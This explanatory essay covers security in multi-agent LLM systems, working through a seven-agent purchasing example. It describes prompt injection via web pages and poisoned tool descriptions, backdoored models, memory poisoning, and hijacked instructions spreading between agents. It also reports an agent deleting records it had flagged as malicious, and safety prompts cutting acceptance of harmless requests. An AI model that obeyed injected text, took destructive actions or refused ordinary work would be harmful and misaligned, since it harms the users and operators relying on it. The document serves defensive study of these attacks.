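# Multi-agent systems with compromised agents: what attackers can control and which safeguards hold

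## Agents, attackers and the two assumptions

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or machines that divide a task among themselves and act on one another's results. Examples include servers that keep copies of the same records in agreement and fleets of warehouse robots. A newer kind consists of LLM agents, which are programs that use a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, to choose their actions.

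A language model by itself only produces text. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes how that text leads to action. The model writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names an operation such as "send email" and supplies its details. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the model then proposes another step. The sequence of calls therefore depends on what the model reads along the way, some of which comes from strangers.

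LLM agents cooperate by sending messages, often through a manager agent. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026), the manager splits the user's task and gives each part to a group of agents with the same role. It then uses an aggregation rule to combine the group's answers into one, and continues until no part remains. Other systems have no manager. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, also tests agents that take turns in a fixed order and agents that hand work to one another as they see fit.

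*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, treats agents as distinct if others can address each one separately and their outputs affect one another. By this definition, two agents may run on the same model and share its weaknesses.

### A purchasing system with seven agents

Suppose a company buys its office equipment through seven LLM agents: a manager, a web reader, four analysts and a payment agent. An employee asks for a monitor. The manager sends the web reader to fetch a supplier's quote and passes it to the four analysts, each of which works out a fair price without seeing the others' answers. The manager combines the four prices into one and tells the payment agent to pay.

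The payment agent cannot move money itself. It sends a request to a payment gateway, a short piece of ordinary code with no language model in it. The gateway rejects payments to any payee not on a list and any single payment above $1,000.

The gateway is a guard, a mechanism meant to block forbidden actions whatever the agents decide. An instruction telling the payment agent never to spend more than $1,000 would not be a guard, because it works only as long as the model obeys it. Muruaga similarly points out that a manipulated model can ignore the common prompt instruction to ask a human before deleting anything.

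### Why some agent will probably fall

The easiest attack on this company needs no break-in. A dishonest supplier can put a sentence on its own web page, addressed to any AI system that reads the page. This is prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it so that the model takes it for an instruction. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent told to summarize a vendor's document and email the summary to the user. A line in the document tells the reader to ignore its earlier instructions and send internal data to an outside address, and the agent may do it.

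Kavathekar and colleagues distinguish direct injection, where the hostile text is in the user's request, from indirect injection, where it arrives through a web page, a document or a tool's output. The purchasing system's first point of exposure to indirect injection is the web reader. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that a message between agents can carry control as well as information, so whatever the web reader passes on may steer the manager or the analysts.

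Better models reduce the problem of prompt injection, but there is reason to doubt that they will end it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares it with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programmers defeated SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that data could never be run as a command. A language model receives both in one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so the NCSC thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully stop prompt injection. The news site The Record reported that the post's author hopes at most to make attacks less likely or less damaging. Training agents on more injection attacks can even make them easier to hijack, according to research that Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. Zorz also warns that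 a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) concludes that an agent's protections should keep working after an attacker has taken over the model, just as an operating system has to stay secure even when its user falls for a phishing email. Injection is only one way a system can end up with a hostile agent. A company may also use a malicious agent from a third party, or an attacker may take over an honest one through an ordinary computer break-in.

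### What a threat model states

Calling the purchasing system "secure" is meaningful only if we specify the attacker. A threat model does this by stating what an attacker wants, knows, controls and cannot affect. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) sets out how Internet standards should discuss security. In it, a threat model identifies the threats that designers worry about and explicitly rules others out of scope. Designers need to exclude some threats because an attacker with enough skill and patience can defeat nearly any system.

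Wang and colleagues describe two broad kinds of attacker goal. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong result, such as a price so far off that the purchase falls through. A targeted attacker wants one particular result, such as a price of $940 for a monitor worth $300.

They also vary what the attacker knows. The strongest attacker sees every honest agent's answer and knows both the aggregation rule and the model behind the manager, while weaker ones lack some or all of this knowledge. They include the strongest case because it gives an upper limit on the danger, though they admit that few real attackers would see all the honest answers.

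Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions an attacker can hold. An attacker may control content or services outside the system (the supplier's web page), act as an authorized user (a crooked employee), control one or more of the agents, or control shared infrastructure such as the coordinator, the message router or the defences themselves. Attackers in the same position can still have different capabilities. For example, two attackers may each control one analyst, but one of them may also be able to alter messages on their way to the manager, or keep influencing the system from one purchase to the next.

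A test result is only evidence about attackers with the limits that the test assumes. Muruaga tested a system that checks permissions outside the model. To simulate a model that had already given in, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the run, just after the agent's first legitimate call. In the four domains of AgentDojo, a standard set of injection tests, the rate of successful data theft fell from between 75% and 100% to zero. The result is strong because it doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack. However, the test assumes, among other things, that the attacker cannot forge signatures or compromise the components that make and enforce permission decisions, so it provides no evidence that the system would stop someone who can edit the permission rules.

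A threat model can also go out of date. Rescorla and Korver's Internet threat model assumes that the computers at both ends of a conversation are uncompromised and that the attacker has nearly complete control of the network between them. Encryption helps a great deal under those assumptions. Rescorla and Korver called it extraordinarily difficult to protect a conversation when one end is compromised, though they thought good design could limit the damage. In *RFC 3552 additions due to evolving Internet thread model*, Arkko and Farrell (2021) considered the model too narrow by then and proposed adding endpoints that are malicious or whose interests differ from the users'. In the purchasing system, a compromised endpoint is the normal case, and an encrypted link between the web reader and the manager would deliver the injected instruction intact.

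### Only some agents, and never the guard

Most defences for multi-agent systems rely on one or both of two assumptions. The first is that the attacker controls only some of the agents, which engineers often write as a corruption bound of at most *f* of *n*. The second is that the attacker cannot reach certain guards.

Wang and colleagues' defence needs both an honest majority in each group of agents and a suitable aggregation rule. With the older rules, their attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases. The new rule runs on the manager, so the defence also has to assume that the attacker cannot reach the manager, although they do not list it among the protected parts. Muruaga assumes as a baseline that a single agent or tool server is compromised and that the enforcement machinery stays intact. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), which deals with a hostile user of one agent, states most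 bluntly that the attacker cannot modify the model, the software that runs it, the tools, the credentials or the defence. A designer who trusts no language model, as *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends, no longer assumes that any agent is honest and relies entirely on the guards.

In the purchasing system the two assumptions protect different things.

| | The gateway is out of reach | The attacker controls the gateway |
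|---|---|---|
| **Some agents stay honest** | Every payment respects the list and the limit, and the honest agents may get the purchase right | Honest agents may notice something wrong, but the attacker pays whomever he likes |
| **The attacker controls all seven** | Every payment respects the list and the limit, but nothing makes any of them a sensible purchase | Nothing is left to rely on |

If the attacker controls all seven agents, the gateway still stops payments to strangers. But it can only refuse payments, so it can't find the company a monitor at a fair price. If the attacker can rewrite the gateway, he has little need to control the agents. Even if four honest analysts agree on $300, he controls the component that counts their answers and acts on the result. Schemes in which agents vote among themselves, with no central counter, have a similar problem, because each honest agent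 still depends on its own code and memory, and on some way to tell who sent a message. The company therefore needs both assumptions to defend the whole purchase, though it can defend parts of it with one.

Yang and colleagues point out that a claim about the fraction of bad agents is incomplete unless the system controls which agents count as members. If a hijacked manager can start ten new analysts, an honest majority among the original four gives little protection.

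### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers call the gateway a trusted component, a term that confuses most people at first. Anderson, in *What Is Security Engineering?* (2020), the opening chapter of his textbook, uses the US National Security Agency (NSA) definition, under which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In his example, an NSA employee caught selling secret keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy.

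Calling a part trusted therefore means that the system depends on it. Having fewer trusted parts leaves less to go wrong, but there tend to be more of them than a diagram suggests. In Muruaga's design, the trusted computing base, which is the set of all trusted components in a system, includes six items, among them the service that establishes identities, the signed configuration and the store of audit records. Palumbo and colleagues include the code that intercepts an agent's actions, the code that traces what influenced each action, and the monitor that decides whether to allow it. They also assume that the policy matches what its owner intended, so their guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the rules themselves permit.

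The purchasing company's trusted base includes the gateway's code, the computer it runs on, the list of payees and everyone who can add a name to that list. The company needs evidence beyond the label "trusted" to judge whether it can rely on them.

### Accidents do not plan

Much of the engineering that makes computers reliable was designed for breakdowns and honest mistakes, and it only partly protects against attackers. Anderson defines security engineering as building systems that stay dependable "in the face of malice, error, or mischance", and says that ordinary software engineering skills deal with error and mischance.

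Some arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose that each of the four analysts misprices one quote in twenty, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that three or more go wrong on the same quote is 4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴, or about one in 2,000, and even then they would have to hit on similar wrong prices to mislead the manager. Now let an attacker write the quote. If the four analysts run on the same model, a sentence that fools one of them will probably fool the rest, and all four will report the price he chose. The figure of one in 2,000 was never about him. (It is too hopeful about accidents as well, since Yang and colleagues note that agents with a shared model or shared sources tend to behave alike.)

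If an analyst misplaces a decimal point and requests $3,000 for a $300 monitor, the gateway's $1,000 limit catches the error. But an attacker who knows the limit can evade it by making repeated requests for $990.

### Questions for the purchasing system

The design looks sensible, and it leaves a good deal open.

- If the supplier's page hijacks the web reader, has the attacker gained an agent that will do anything, or one that merely repeats a false price?
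- Can the payment agent reach the bank by some path that avoids the gateway? Can any agent add a name to the list of payees?
- With the gateway working perfectly, how much can the attacker still take through payments of $990 to a supplier on the list, and can he stop the company from buying anything at all?
- Does the web reader need the ability to send messages to the payment agent, and what would the company lose by removing it?
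- How many of the four analysts can lie before the manager's price is wrong? Does the number mean anything when all four read the same quote from the same web reader, or when the liar is the manager?
- An analyst might report one price to the manager and another to a fellow analyst. Would a small tamper-proof device inside each agent, too simple to do the agent's work, be enough to prevent that?
- If the seven agents drove forklifts instead of buying monitors, what would it mean for a guard to refuse? A refused payment leaves the money where it was, but a forklift at speed keeps moving.

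## What it means for an agent to be compromised

If the supplier's page hijacks the web reader in the purchasing system, the attacker may gain a little control over it or a lot. The web reader might work normally except for repeating a false price, or it might send the manager any message the attacker chooses. A defence that can handle a false price may be useless against an agent that sends whatever the attacker chooses. A threat model therefore has to state how much control the attacker has over each compromised agent, as well as how many agents the attacker can compromise.

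### Degrees of control

The mildest failure is a crash, in which the agent stops and sends nothing more. An attacker who crashes one analyst removes one of four prices. The manager will notice the missing price, but it may have to wait a while to tell whether the analyst has crashed or is just slow.

An omission is harder to diagnose because the agent keeps running while some of its messages never arrive. Brazitikos and Zikas (2024) point out that the usual models of faulty participants cover only crashes and hostile control, and that neither describes a correct participant with a temporary network failure. An attacker may also be able to choose which messages to suppress. If he blocks only those in which an analyst agent objects to a price, the analyst still appears to work normally.

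With altered observations, the attacker chooses what the agent sees and the agent does the rest correctly. An analyst that receives a false quote of $940 and works out a fair price from it is following its procedure faithfully. It still counts as compromised, because the attacker controls its input. His power has a limit, though: he can only get answers that the procedure would produce from some input. If the analyst compares each quote with the company's past purchases and never reports more than twice the usual price, no false quote will push it past that figure. (Attacks on what a robot's sensors detect belong to this degree too.)

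Altered instructions remove the limit, because the analyst may now ignore the past purchases altogether. The attacker still depends on the model to follow the instructions, and it may refuse or fail. The model's own warnings offer little protection. In one of the TAMAS experiments, Kavathekar and colleagues saw an agent flag a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious and then delete them anyway. For LLM agents, altered observations and altered instructions are hard to separate, since one web page can contain both a false price and a command, and the attacker cannot be sure which of them the model will act on.

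The most severe degree is a Byzantine fault, where the agent may do anything. It can tell the manager $940 and a fellow analyst $300, or behave correctly for months and lie once. It can also fall silent or act as if it had read a false quote, so a defence that tolerates Byzantine agents also tolerates all the milder failures. Such defences usually need more agents to tolerate the same number of faults, so designers assume a milder fault when they can justify it.

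Reading without interfering doesn't fit on this scale. An attacker who can only read an analyst's memory changes nothing in the system, but he learns the honest price before he makes up his own. *Trading Correctness for Privacy in Unconditional Multi-party Computation* (Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer) therefore sets separate limits on how many participants an attacker may fully control, how many others he may only read, and how many more he may stop from computing, all at the same time.

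The meaning of "Byzantine agent" varies between fields. Kavathekar and colleagues use it for an agent that produces inconsistent or nonsensical output, which they note is easier to detect than persuasion. In the wider sense used here, a Byzantine agent can be as persuasive as its controller wants, so their results for that attack do not show the worst that a Byzantine agent can do.

### How an attacker gains control

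The simplest way to control an agent is to supply it. Wang and colleagues note that a system may include agents from untrusted third parties, and an attacker who supplies one has full control of it from the start, without breaking in. They add that when several organisations each run part of a system, every agent run by a dishonest organisation may be hostile. He, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Vulnerability Analysis is Necessary for Trustworthy LLM-MAS*, expect this kind of attack to become more practical as new protocols let agents from different sources work together, because weak identity checks could admit an agent with fake credentials.

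An attacker who breaks into the computer that runs an agent gains the same degree of control over that agent and every other agent on the computer. An attacker who reaches only the network between computers can still read and rewrite unprotected messages. The manager cannot tell an intact analyst whose messages have been rewritten from one that is lying. He et al. cite experiments on this attack with four communication layouts. Systems laid out as a tree or at random withstood the attack better than those in which agents formed a chain or all talked to one another.

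Injected text gives an attacker less certain control, and the degree of control depends on how the agents are arranged as well as on the model. Kavathekar and colleagues ran the same attacks on ten models in several layouts. Indirect injection succeeded in 27% of cases on average in a system run by a manager agent, and in 56% when the agents took turns in a fixed order. Direct injection succeeded in about 82% of cases under the same manager. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these percentages are a poor guide to current models. The gap between 27% and 56% is more informative, because only the arrangement of the agents changed.

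A poisoned tool can compromise an agent through its description or its results. Many agents now get their tools from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Each tool comes with a description that the model reads. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, describes how a malicious server can hide instructions in that description while looking to the agent like any legitimate provider. The server can also return false results, which changes what the agent observes but not its instructions. The damage can spread to other agents. In the survey's example of a system with a planner and an executor, a bad tool corrupts the executor's output, which in turn corrupts the planner's next decisions.

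The last route is a backdoored model, which someone has trained to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. A company that installs an unverified model may run it for a year without noticing the backdoor, and tests that lack the trigger won't reveal it. Poisoned memory can cause a similar delay. According to Chu, a document that an agent retrieves during a routine search can corrupt its long-term memory and influence an unrelated task weeks later. Because of these delays, watching which agents misbehave now is not enough to count the compromised ones. Chu cites one attack that planted false memories through ordinary queries alone, with a 98.2% success rate. Among the 116 papers in the survey, Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks built up over several sessions.

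### Two attackers compared

Kavathekar et al. and Wang et al. both study teams of LLM agents in education, finance, healthcare, law and news, but they consider quite different attackers.

| | Kavathekar and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **System** | Four agents with different roles | A manager and four groups of ten agents |
| **What the attacker controls** | Text in the user's request or in outside content, the standing instructions of some agents, and extra tools | Everything that the compromised agents send to the manager |
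| **Compromised agents** | One, or several acting together | Two of the ten in one group |
| **What the attacker knows** | The agents' roles and tools, but not the inner workings of their models | Everything about his own agents, and in some tests also the honest answers, the aggregation rule and the manager's model |
| **What counts as success** | The system carries out the harmful task | The final answer is wrong, or matches the attacker's choice |

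Suppose each attacker targets an analyst in the purchasing system. The attacker in TAMAS alters the analyst's standing instructions and relies on the model to follow them. Wang and colleagues' attacker writes the analyst's answer himself, so he has Byzantine control, but only over what the analyst reports to the manager.

This difference matters most for collusion, in which compromised agents coordinate their behaviour. Kavathekar and colleagues told agents to cooperate on a harmful task. Averaged over the ten models, their figures give success rates of only 3% to 13%, depending on the layout. They explain that often one colluder completed the task while the other failed, which lowered the score. These low rates don't show that collusion is a minor threat, because a single attacker who writes both agents' answers can easily coordinate them.

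In the most restrictive test by Wang and colleagues, such an attacker knew only about his own agents. He controlled two of ten agents in one group, and a manager simply summarised its agents' answers. When he wanted any wrong answer, the final answer was wrong in 61% of the news tasks, including tasks the system would have got wrong without him. When he wanted one particular false answer, he got it in 49%. Summarising answers in this way can give even a small minority of agents a large influence on the result.

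### Which agents can fall together

A corruption bound of *f* out of *n* agents treats the agents as interchangeable. If *f* is 1, the attacker may control any one of the four analysts, and if *f* is 2, any two. The bound doesn't reflect that some pairs are much more likely to be compromised together than others, for instance because they run on the same computer.

Hirt and Maurer (2000), in *Player Simulation and General Adversary Structures in Perfect Multiparty Computation*, replaced the limit on how many participants an attacker can control with an adversary structure, which lists every set of participants that the attacker might control at once. Hirt and Tschudi, in *Efficient General-Adversary Multi-Party Computation*, write this structure as *Z* = {*Z*₁, …, *Z*ₗ}, where each *Z*ᵢ is a subset of *P*, the set of all participants. The participants that the attacker controls must all belong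 to one of these sets. A limit of *f* compromised participants is the special case in which *Z* contains every set of up to *f* participants.

The subject of both papers is secure multi-party computation, in which participants jointly work out a result from private inputs without a trusted central party. Hirt and Tschudi state exactly when this is possible against an attacker with full control of his victims:

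- A protocol with no chance of error exists if and only if no three sets in *Z* together cover all of *P*. For a plain bound, this means that *f* must be less than *n*/3 (or, written another way, that *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1).
- If the participants accept a tiny chance of error, or rely on cryptography, a protocol exists if and only if no two sets cover all of *P*. For a plain bound, *f* must be less than *n*/2.

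A list of which agents can be compromised together is more precise than a bound on how many can be. Suppose analysts A and B run on one model, C and D each run on a model of their own, and the attacker can compromise one model at a time. The structure is {A, B}, {C}, {D}. No two of these sets cover all four analysts, so the weaker condition holds. A bound would have to be *f* = 2 to allow for A and B being compromised together, but it would then allow the same for C and D. The pairs {A, B} and {C, D} cover all four analysts, so the condition would fail, even though the attacker can't compromise C and D together.

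If the company adds an analyst E on a fourth model, even the stricter condition holds, because the three sets that cover the most analysts, {A, B} and any two of the others, cover only four of the five. Under a plain bound of *f* = 2, meeting that condition would take seven analysts. But if all the analysts run on the same model, one set in the structure contains all of them, and both conditions fail however many analysts the company adds.

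The list can become very long. Hirt and Tschudi expect about a million sets for 25 participants. In older protocols, communication grew with the cube of the number of sets. They reduced this to the square for protocols with no chance of error, and made it directly proportional for protocols with a tiny chance of error. Four analysts have only 16 subsets, so length is hardly a problem for a small team of agents. Getting the list right is harder, because the company would need to know which analysts share a model, a computer, a supplier or a source of information. The list would omit any shared weakness the company overlooked.

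### When the attacker chooses

In Hirt and Tschudi's model, the attacker must choose which agents to corrupt before the protocol starts, which is called static corruption. An adaptive attacker can choose during the protocol, after seeing what has happened so far.

Whether an attacker is static or adaptive can decide whether a safeguard works. If a company has a hundred approval agents and draws one at random to check each large purchase, a static attacker who controls five of them has a 5% chance that one of his is drawn. An adaptive attacker who can compromise five waits for the draw and then attacks the chosen agent. If he can compromise it in time, random selection gives no protection. Wang and colleagues fix the two compromised agents for each task, so their results concern a static attacker.

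Mobile corruption, in which an attacker's viruses move from machine to machine, is worse still. In Ostrovsky and Yung's *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, the attacker controls at most a fixed fraction of the machines in any one round, but may infect every machine over many rounds. The paper assumes that defenders can detect infections as fast as he spreads them. If he takes over a new analyst every day and the company cleans one every day, only one is compromised at a time (*f* = 1), but after four days he may have read the memory of all four.

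The cleaning assumption may not suit LLM agents. Restarting an analyst clears its current conversation. But if the hostile text is in long-term memory or still on the supplier's page, the analyst will read it again, and the restart will have protected the company for only an hour or so.

### Four analysts on one model

The calculation for honest mistakes in the purchasing system assumed that analysts err independently. Engineers once hoped that ordinary programs written by separate teams would also err independently. They proposed having the teams work from the same specification, running their programs side by side and taking the majority answer.

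Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test inputs. The individual programs were very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input over 1,200 times, far more often than expected if failures were independent. Some inputs were harder to handle, and programmers who had never spoken to one another made mistakes on the same ones. Majority voting could still help, but less than multiplying the programs' individual failure probabilities would suggest.

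Language models have much more in common than those students did. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture tended to err together. So did the larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so choosing the best model from each vendor may not make their errors independent. These were ordinary mistakes on test questions, and hostile text may produce a different pattern.

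Even a small overlap in the analysts' errors makes them much more likely to fail together. Suppose again that each analyst misprices one quote in twenty, and that a fifth of those errors come from quotes that mislead every copy of the model. Then all four analysts are wrong together on at least 1% of quotes, about twenty times the earlier figure of one in 2,000 for three or more errors on the same quote. Using forty analysts instead of four would not lower that 1%.

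An attacker who can use the same model doesn't have to rely on that 1% chance. He can test wordings in private until he finds one that works, then put it on his page. Copies of a model don't always behave identically, because they choose their words partly at random and may have different instructions, so the wording may fail on one or two of the four analysts. The company cannot count on that, so a cautious threat model would assume that all four can be compromised together and include the set {A, B, C, D} in the adversary structure. If all four are compromised, the manager may take their agreement as confirmation.

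Using four different models would probably help, though it is hard to say by how much. Kavathekar and colleagues found that attacks through the user's request had similar success rates on open and commercial models. Instructions hidden in outside content succeeded considerably less often on commercial models, with rates of 16% against 39% for open models in one manager-led layout. Neither result shows how much mixing models would help, because two models can each fail against half the attacks without failing against the same half. Different models also give no protection against a false price that all four analysts receive from the same web reader.

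### When the number grows during a run

Agents that read one another's messages can also spread a compromise without further action by the attacker. A bound on the number of compromised agents that holds at the start of a task may then no longer hold by the end.

Two studies from 2024 showed that a compromise can spread from one agent to others. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that could read text and images and chatted in random pairs. They placed one manipulated image in one agent's memory, and almost all the agents eventually became infected. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari used text instructions that agents copied into their messages to other agents. The instructions spread even when the agents did not share all their communications.

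A simple model explains how fast an infection can spread. Suppose that in each round every infected agent contacts one other agent and infects it with probability *β*, and that each infected agent recovers with probability *γ*. While infections are rare, their number changes by a factor of about 1 + *β* − *γ* per round. If every contact succeeds and nobody recovers, the number doubles each round, and twenty doublings turn one infected agent into about a million. The spread slows once infected agents mostly meet each other. If *γ* is larger than *β*, the infection tends to die out, so a defence can contain an outbreak without stopping every transmission. Gu and colleagues derived a condition of this kind for their own simulation, but they left open how to build a practical defence that meets it.

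In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven LLM agents, a more realistic setting than random chats between a million agents. One agent managed the project and another operated the laboratory robot. After the agents had started a normal research task, the experimenters sent one of the other five an instruction designed to make the robot cause an explosion. They ran each of 12 versions of the instruction three times, for 36 runs per combination of model and defence.

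Averaged over five OpenAI models, 23% of the runs without a defence ended in an explosion. In one run that Peigné and colleagues trace, the attacker's instruction passed from the first agent to a colleague, then to the manager, and then to the robot's operator. The attacker had contacted one agent, and four of the seven acted for the attacker by the end. The agents also reworded the instruction as they passed it on, so a filter that looks for the original text could miss the later versions.

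Peigné and colleagues tested two kinds of defence. The first added general safety instructions telling agents to beware of suspicious messages. The second, which they call a vaccine, placed a false memory at the start of an agent's history, in which the agent had received a malicious request unrelated to explosions and handled it safely. Each defence had a passive form, in which the agent only refuses, and an active form, in which it also warns other agents.

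A team whose members refuse every unusual request would be safe from many attacks but not very useful. To measure this loss of usefulness, researchers gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how often the agents complied.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| **Passive instructions** | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| **Active instructions** | 87.8% | 60.7% |
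| **Passive vaccine** | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| **Active vaccine** | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The "tax" in the title is clear with the safety instructions, as one version of GPT-4o accepted 92% of the harmless requests without a defence and only 17% with active instructions. The vaccines barely reduced acceptance of these requests. The active vaccine gave the best average protection, but one run in ten still ended in an explosion. Results also differed sharply between models. The passive vaccine stopped every attack on one version of GPT-4o but made no difference to GPT-4o mini, which failed in half its runs with or without it.

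These figures come from one imaginary laboratory, simple attacks and models that developers have since replaced. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that willingness to accept odd requests is only a rough proxy for cooperation, because they did not measure whether the defended teams got their research done. Their main score counts explosions, not infected agents, so a designer cannot use it to get a value for *f*. The experiments do show that messages between agents can help the defender. In one run with the active vaccine, the first agent followed the malicious instruction and passed it on, but the agents that received it refused and warned the rest, and the attack went no further.

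The purchasing system has the same number of agents and a similar weak spot. The four analysts never see one another's answers, so one hijacked analyst cannot infect the others directly, but the manager writes to all of them. If the web reader's message hijacks the manager, the manager's next message can carry the attacker's instruction to every analyst before any of them has worked out a price. The value of *f* that matters is therefore the one when the manager combines their answers.

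## When a guard cannot be overridden

If one message can turn a manager and four analysts in a single round, the company cannot safely rest its whole defence on counting honest agents. The payment gateway offers protection of a different kind. The argument for it has three premises:

1. Every consequential action passes through the guard.
2. No compromised agent can alter the guard, its policy or the facts on which it decides.
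3. The policy forbids the harm.

If all three are true, and the guard applies its policy without error, the harm does not occur. This does not depend on how many agents are honest or how good their models are, so it holds even if the attacker controls all seven. Suppose the payment agent tries to send $5,000 to a stranger. The request has to go through the gateway, no agent can change the gateway's payee list or its limit, and the rules reject the payment.

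Premise 3 depends on what the policy's author foresaw, and even a perfect guard will let harm through if its policy is poor. Premises 1 and 2 concern how the guard fits into the system, a problem engineers have worked on for more than fifty years.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but anyone allowed to write programs for it might write one that took it over. To prevent this, James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. In the purchasing system, the payment agent's row would have "may request payments" in the gateway's column and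 nothing in the bank's.

Anderson required the guard to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze and test completely. Engineers now often use four requirements, abbreviated NEAT: non-bypassable, evaluable, always invoked, and tamper-proof. The longer list separately requires that no route goes around the guard and that the guard checks every use of the route it controls.

The gateway is non-bypassable if the company's money cannot leave by any other route. This is hard to establish because the other routes may not look like payments. For example, even if the payment agent has no bank password, the web reader may use a browser in which an employee once saved the company's credit card. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI agents to find their weaknesses, found similar routes. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* explains that an agent with no tool for running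 commands may still get code to run if it can write to files that other programs later execute.

To be always invoked, the gateway has to check every payment. If it checks a standing order only when someone sets it up, an attacker who can raise the amount later can avoid the check. Exceptions are sometimes unavoidable, but under Anderson's rule, any program that bypasses the check becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. If the company's payroll software pays staff directly through the bank, the company has to examine that software as carefully as the gateway.

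Tamperproofing has to cover the facts that the gateway's rules depend on, as well as its code, payment limit and list of payees. Suppose the company adds a rule that the gateway pays only for goods that have arrived, and an agent keeps the delivery records. If that agent is compromised, it can mark undelivered goods as "received", and the gateway will pay for them even though no one has tampered with the gateway itself.

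The gateway does well on the remaining requirement, because it makes only two comparisons. A reviewer could read the code in an afternoon and try $1,000.00, $1,000.01, a negative amount and a sum in yen. Tests alone would prove much less about a larger guard. Anderson discusses "tiger teams", specialists whom an owner asks to break into a system. When they get in, they have found a flaw, but when they fail, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure. (None of the efforts he knew of had failed.)

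He also showed how a Honeywell computer of the time failed all three of his requirements. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but a program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself would also have failed as the guard, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. It wasn't tamper-proof either, since attackers had broken into it in several exercises.

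### Why the trusted base should be small

The gateway's code is only part of its trusted computing base. According to Anderson, a reference monitor also depends on correct identification of users, physical protection of the equipment and communication lines, and working hardware. He wanted people with security clearances to write the mechanism in a secure environment, and he wanted checks on the tools that turned their code into a running program, since those tools could also introduce a backdoor.

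The risk grows with the number of components. If each component had a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of six would be compromised that year would be 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 6%. With fifty components, it would be about 40%. The real chances differ between components and are not independent, but adding a component does not make the others safer.

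Size also affects how much evidence the owner can get that a program works. If the program is small enough, mathematicians can prove that its code meets its specification instead of relying on tests. Researchers at the Australian institute NICTA did this for seL4, the core of an operating system. Nobody has done it for a complete commercial operating system, which is much larger.

A short program can still have a large trusted base. If forty employees can log in to the server that runs the gateway, the trusted base includes all forty accounts. New features also enlarge it. For example, the gateway might be changed to read suppliers' invoices directly from PDF files. Software that reads PDFs is complicated, and the files come from outsiders, so a flaw in the software could give a supplier control of the gateway. It would be safer for a separate program to read the invoice and pass on only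 a payee and an amount, provided that the gateway then pays exactly the amount it has checked.

### Six kinds of guard

Products called "guardrails" range from a sentence in a prompt to a separate machine. The table lists six kinds, from easiest to hardest to override, assuming each is installed properly.

| Guard | What gets an attacker past it | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction in a prompt** | Text that leads the model to ignore the instruction | Samples of the model's behaviour |
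| **Refusals trained into a model** | Text that avoids or overcomes the training | Samples of the model's behaviour |
| **A second model acting as judge** | Text that misleads the agent and the judge | Samples of the judge's verdicts |
| **Policy engine in ordinary code** | A route around it, a flaw in it, or control of its rules or facts | The rules and the code, if they are short |
| **Operating-system isolation** | A flaw in the operating system or a wrong setting | The settings, but rarely the whole operating system |
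| **Hardware** | Physical access, a design flaw or a wrong setting | All of a simple device, but little of a complex chip |

The first three depend on how a language model responds to text. The protection NVIDIA's team met most often was a prompt telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model judging its inputs or outputs. The team regularly got past both. Agents often complied when given a plausible cover story, and judges tended to approve routine programming commands, which agents need for their work, even when hostile input had made those commands dangerous. The post is evidence that such guards fail under a determined attack, but it gives no success rates. Palumbo and colleagues also cite several studies, including *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), in which attackers got past trained defences or attack detectors by adapting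 to them.

A separate judge is still somewhat better than an instruction to the agent, because the agent cannot edit the judge's prompt and the attacker has to find text that works on both models. If both are copies of the same model, though, that may be little harder than finding text that works on one.

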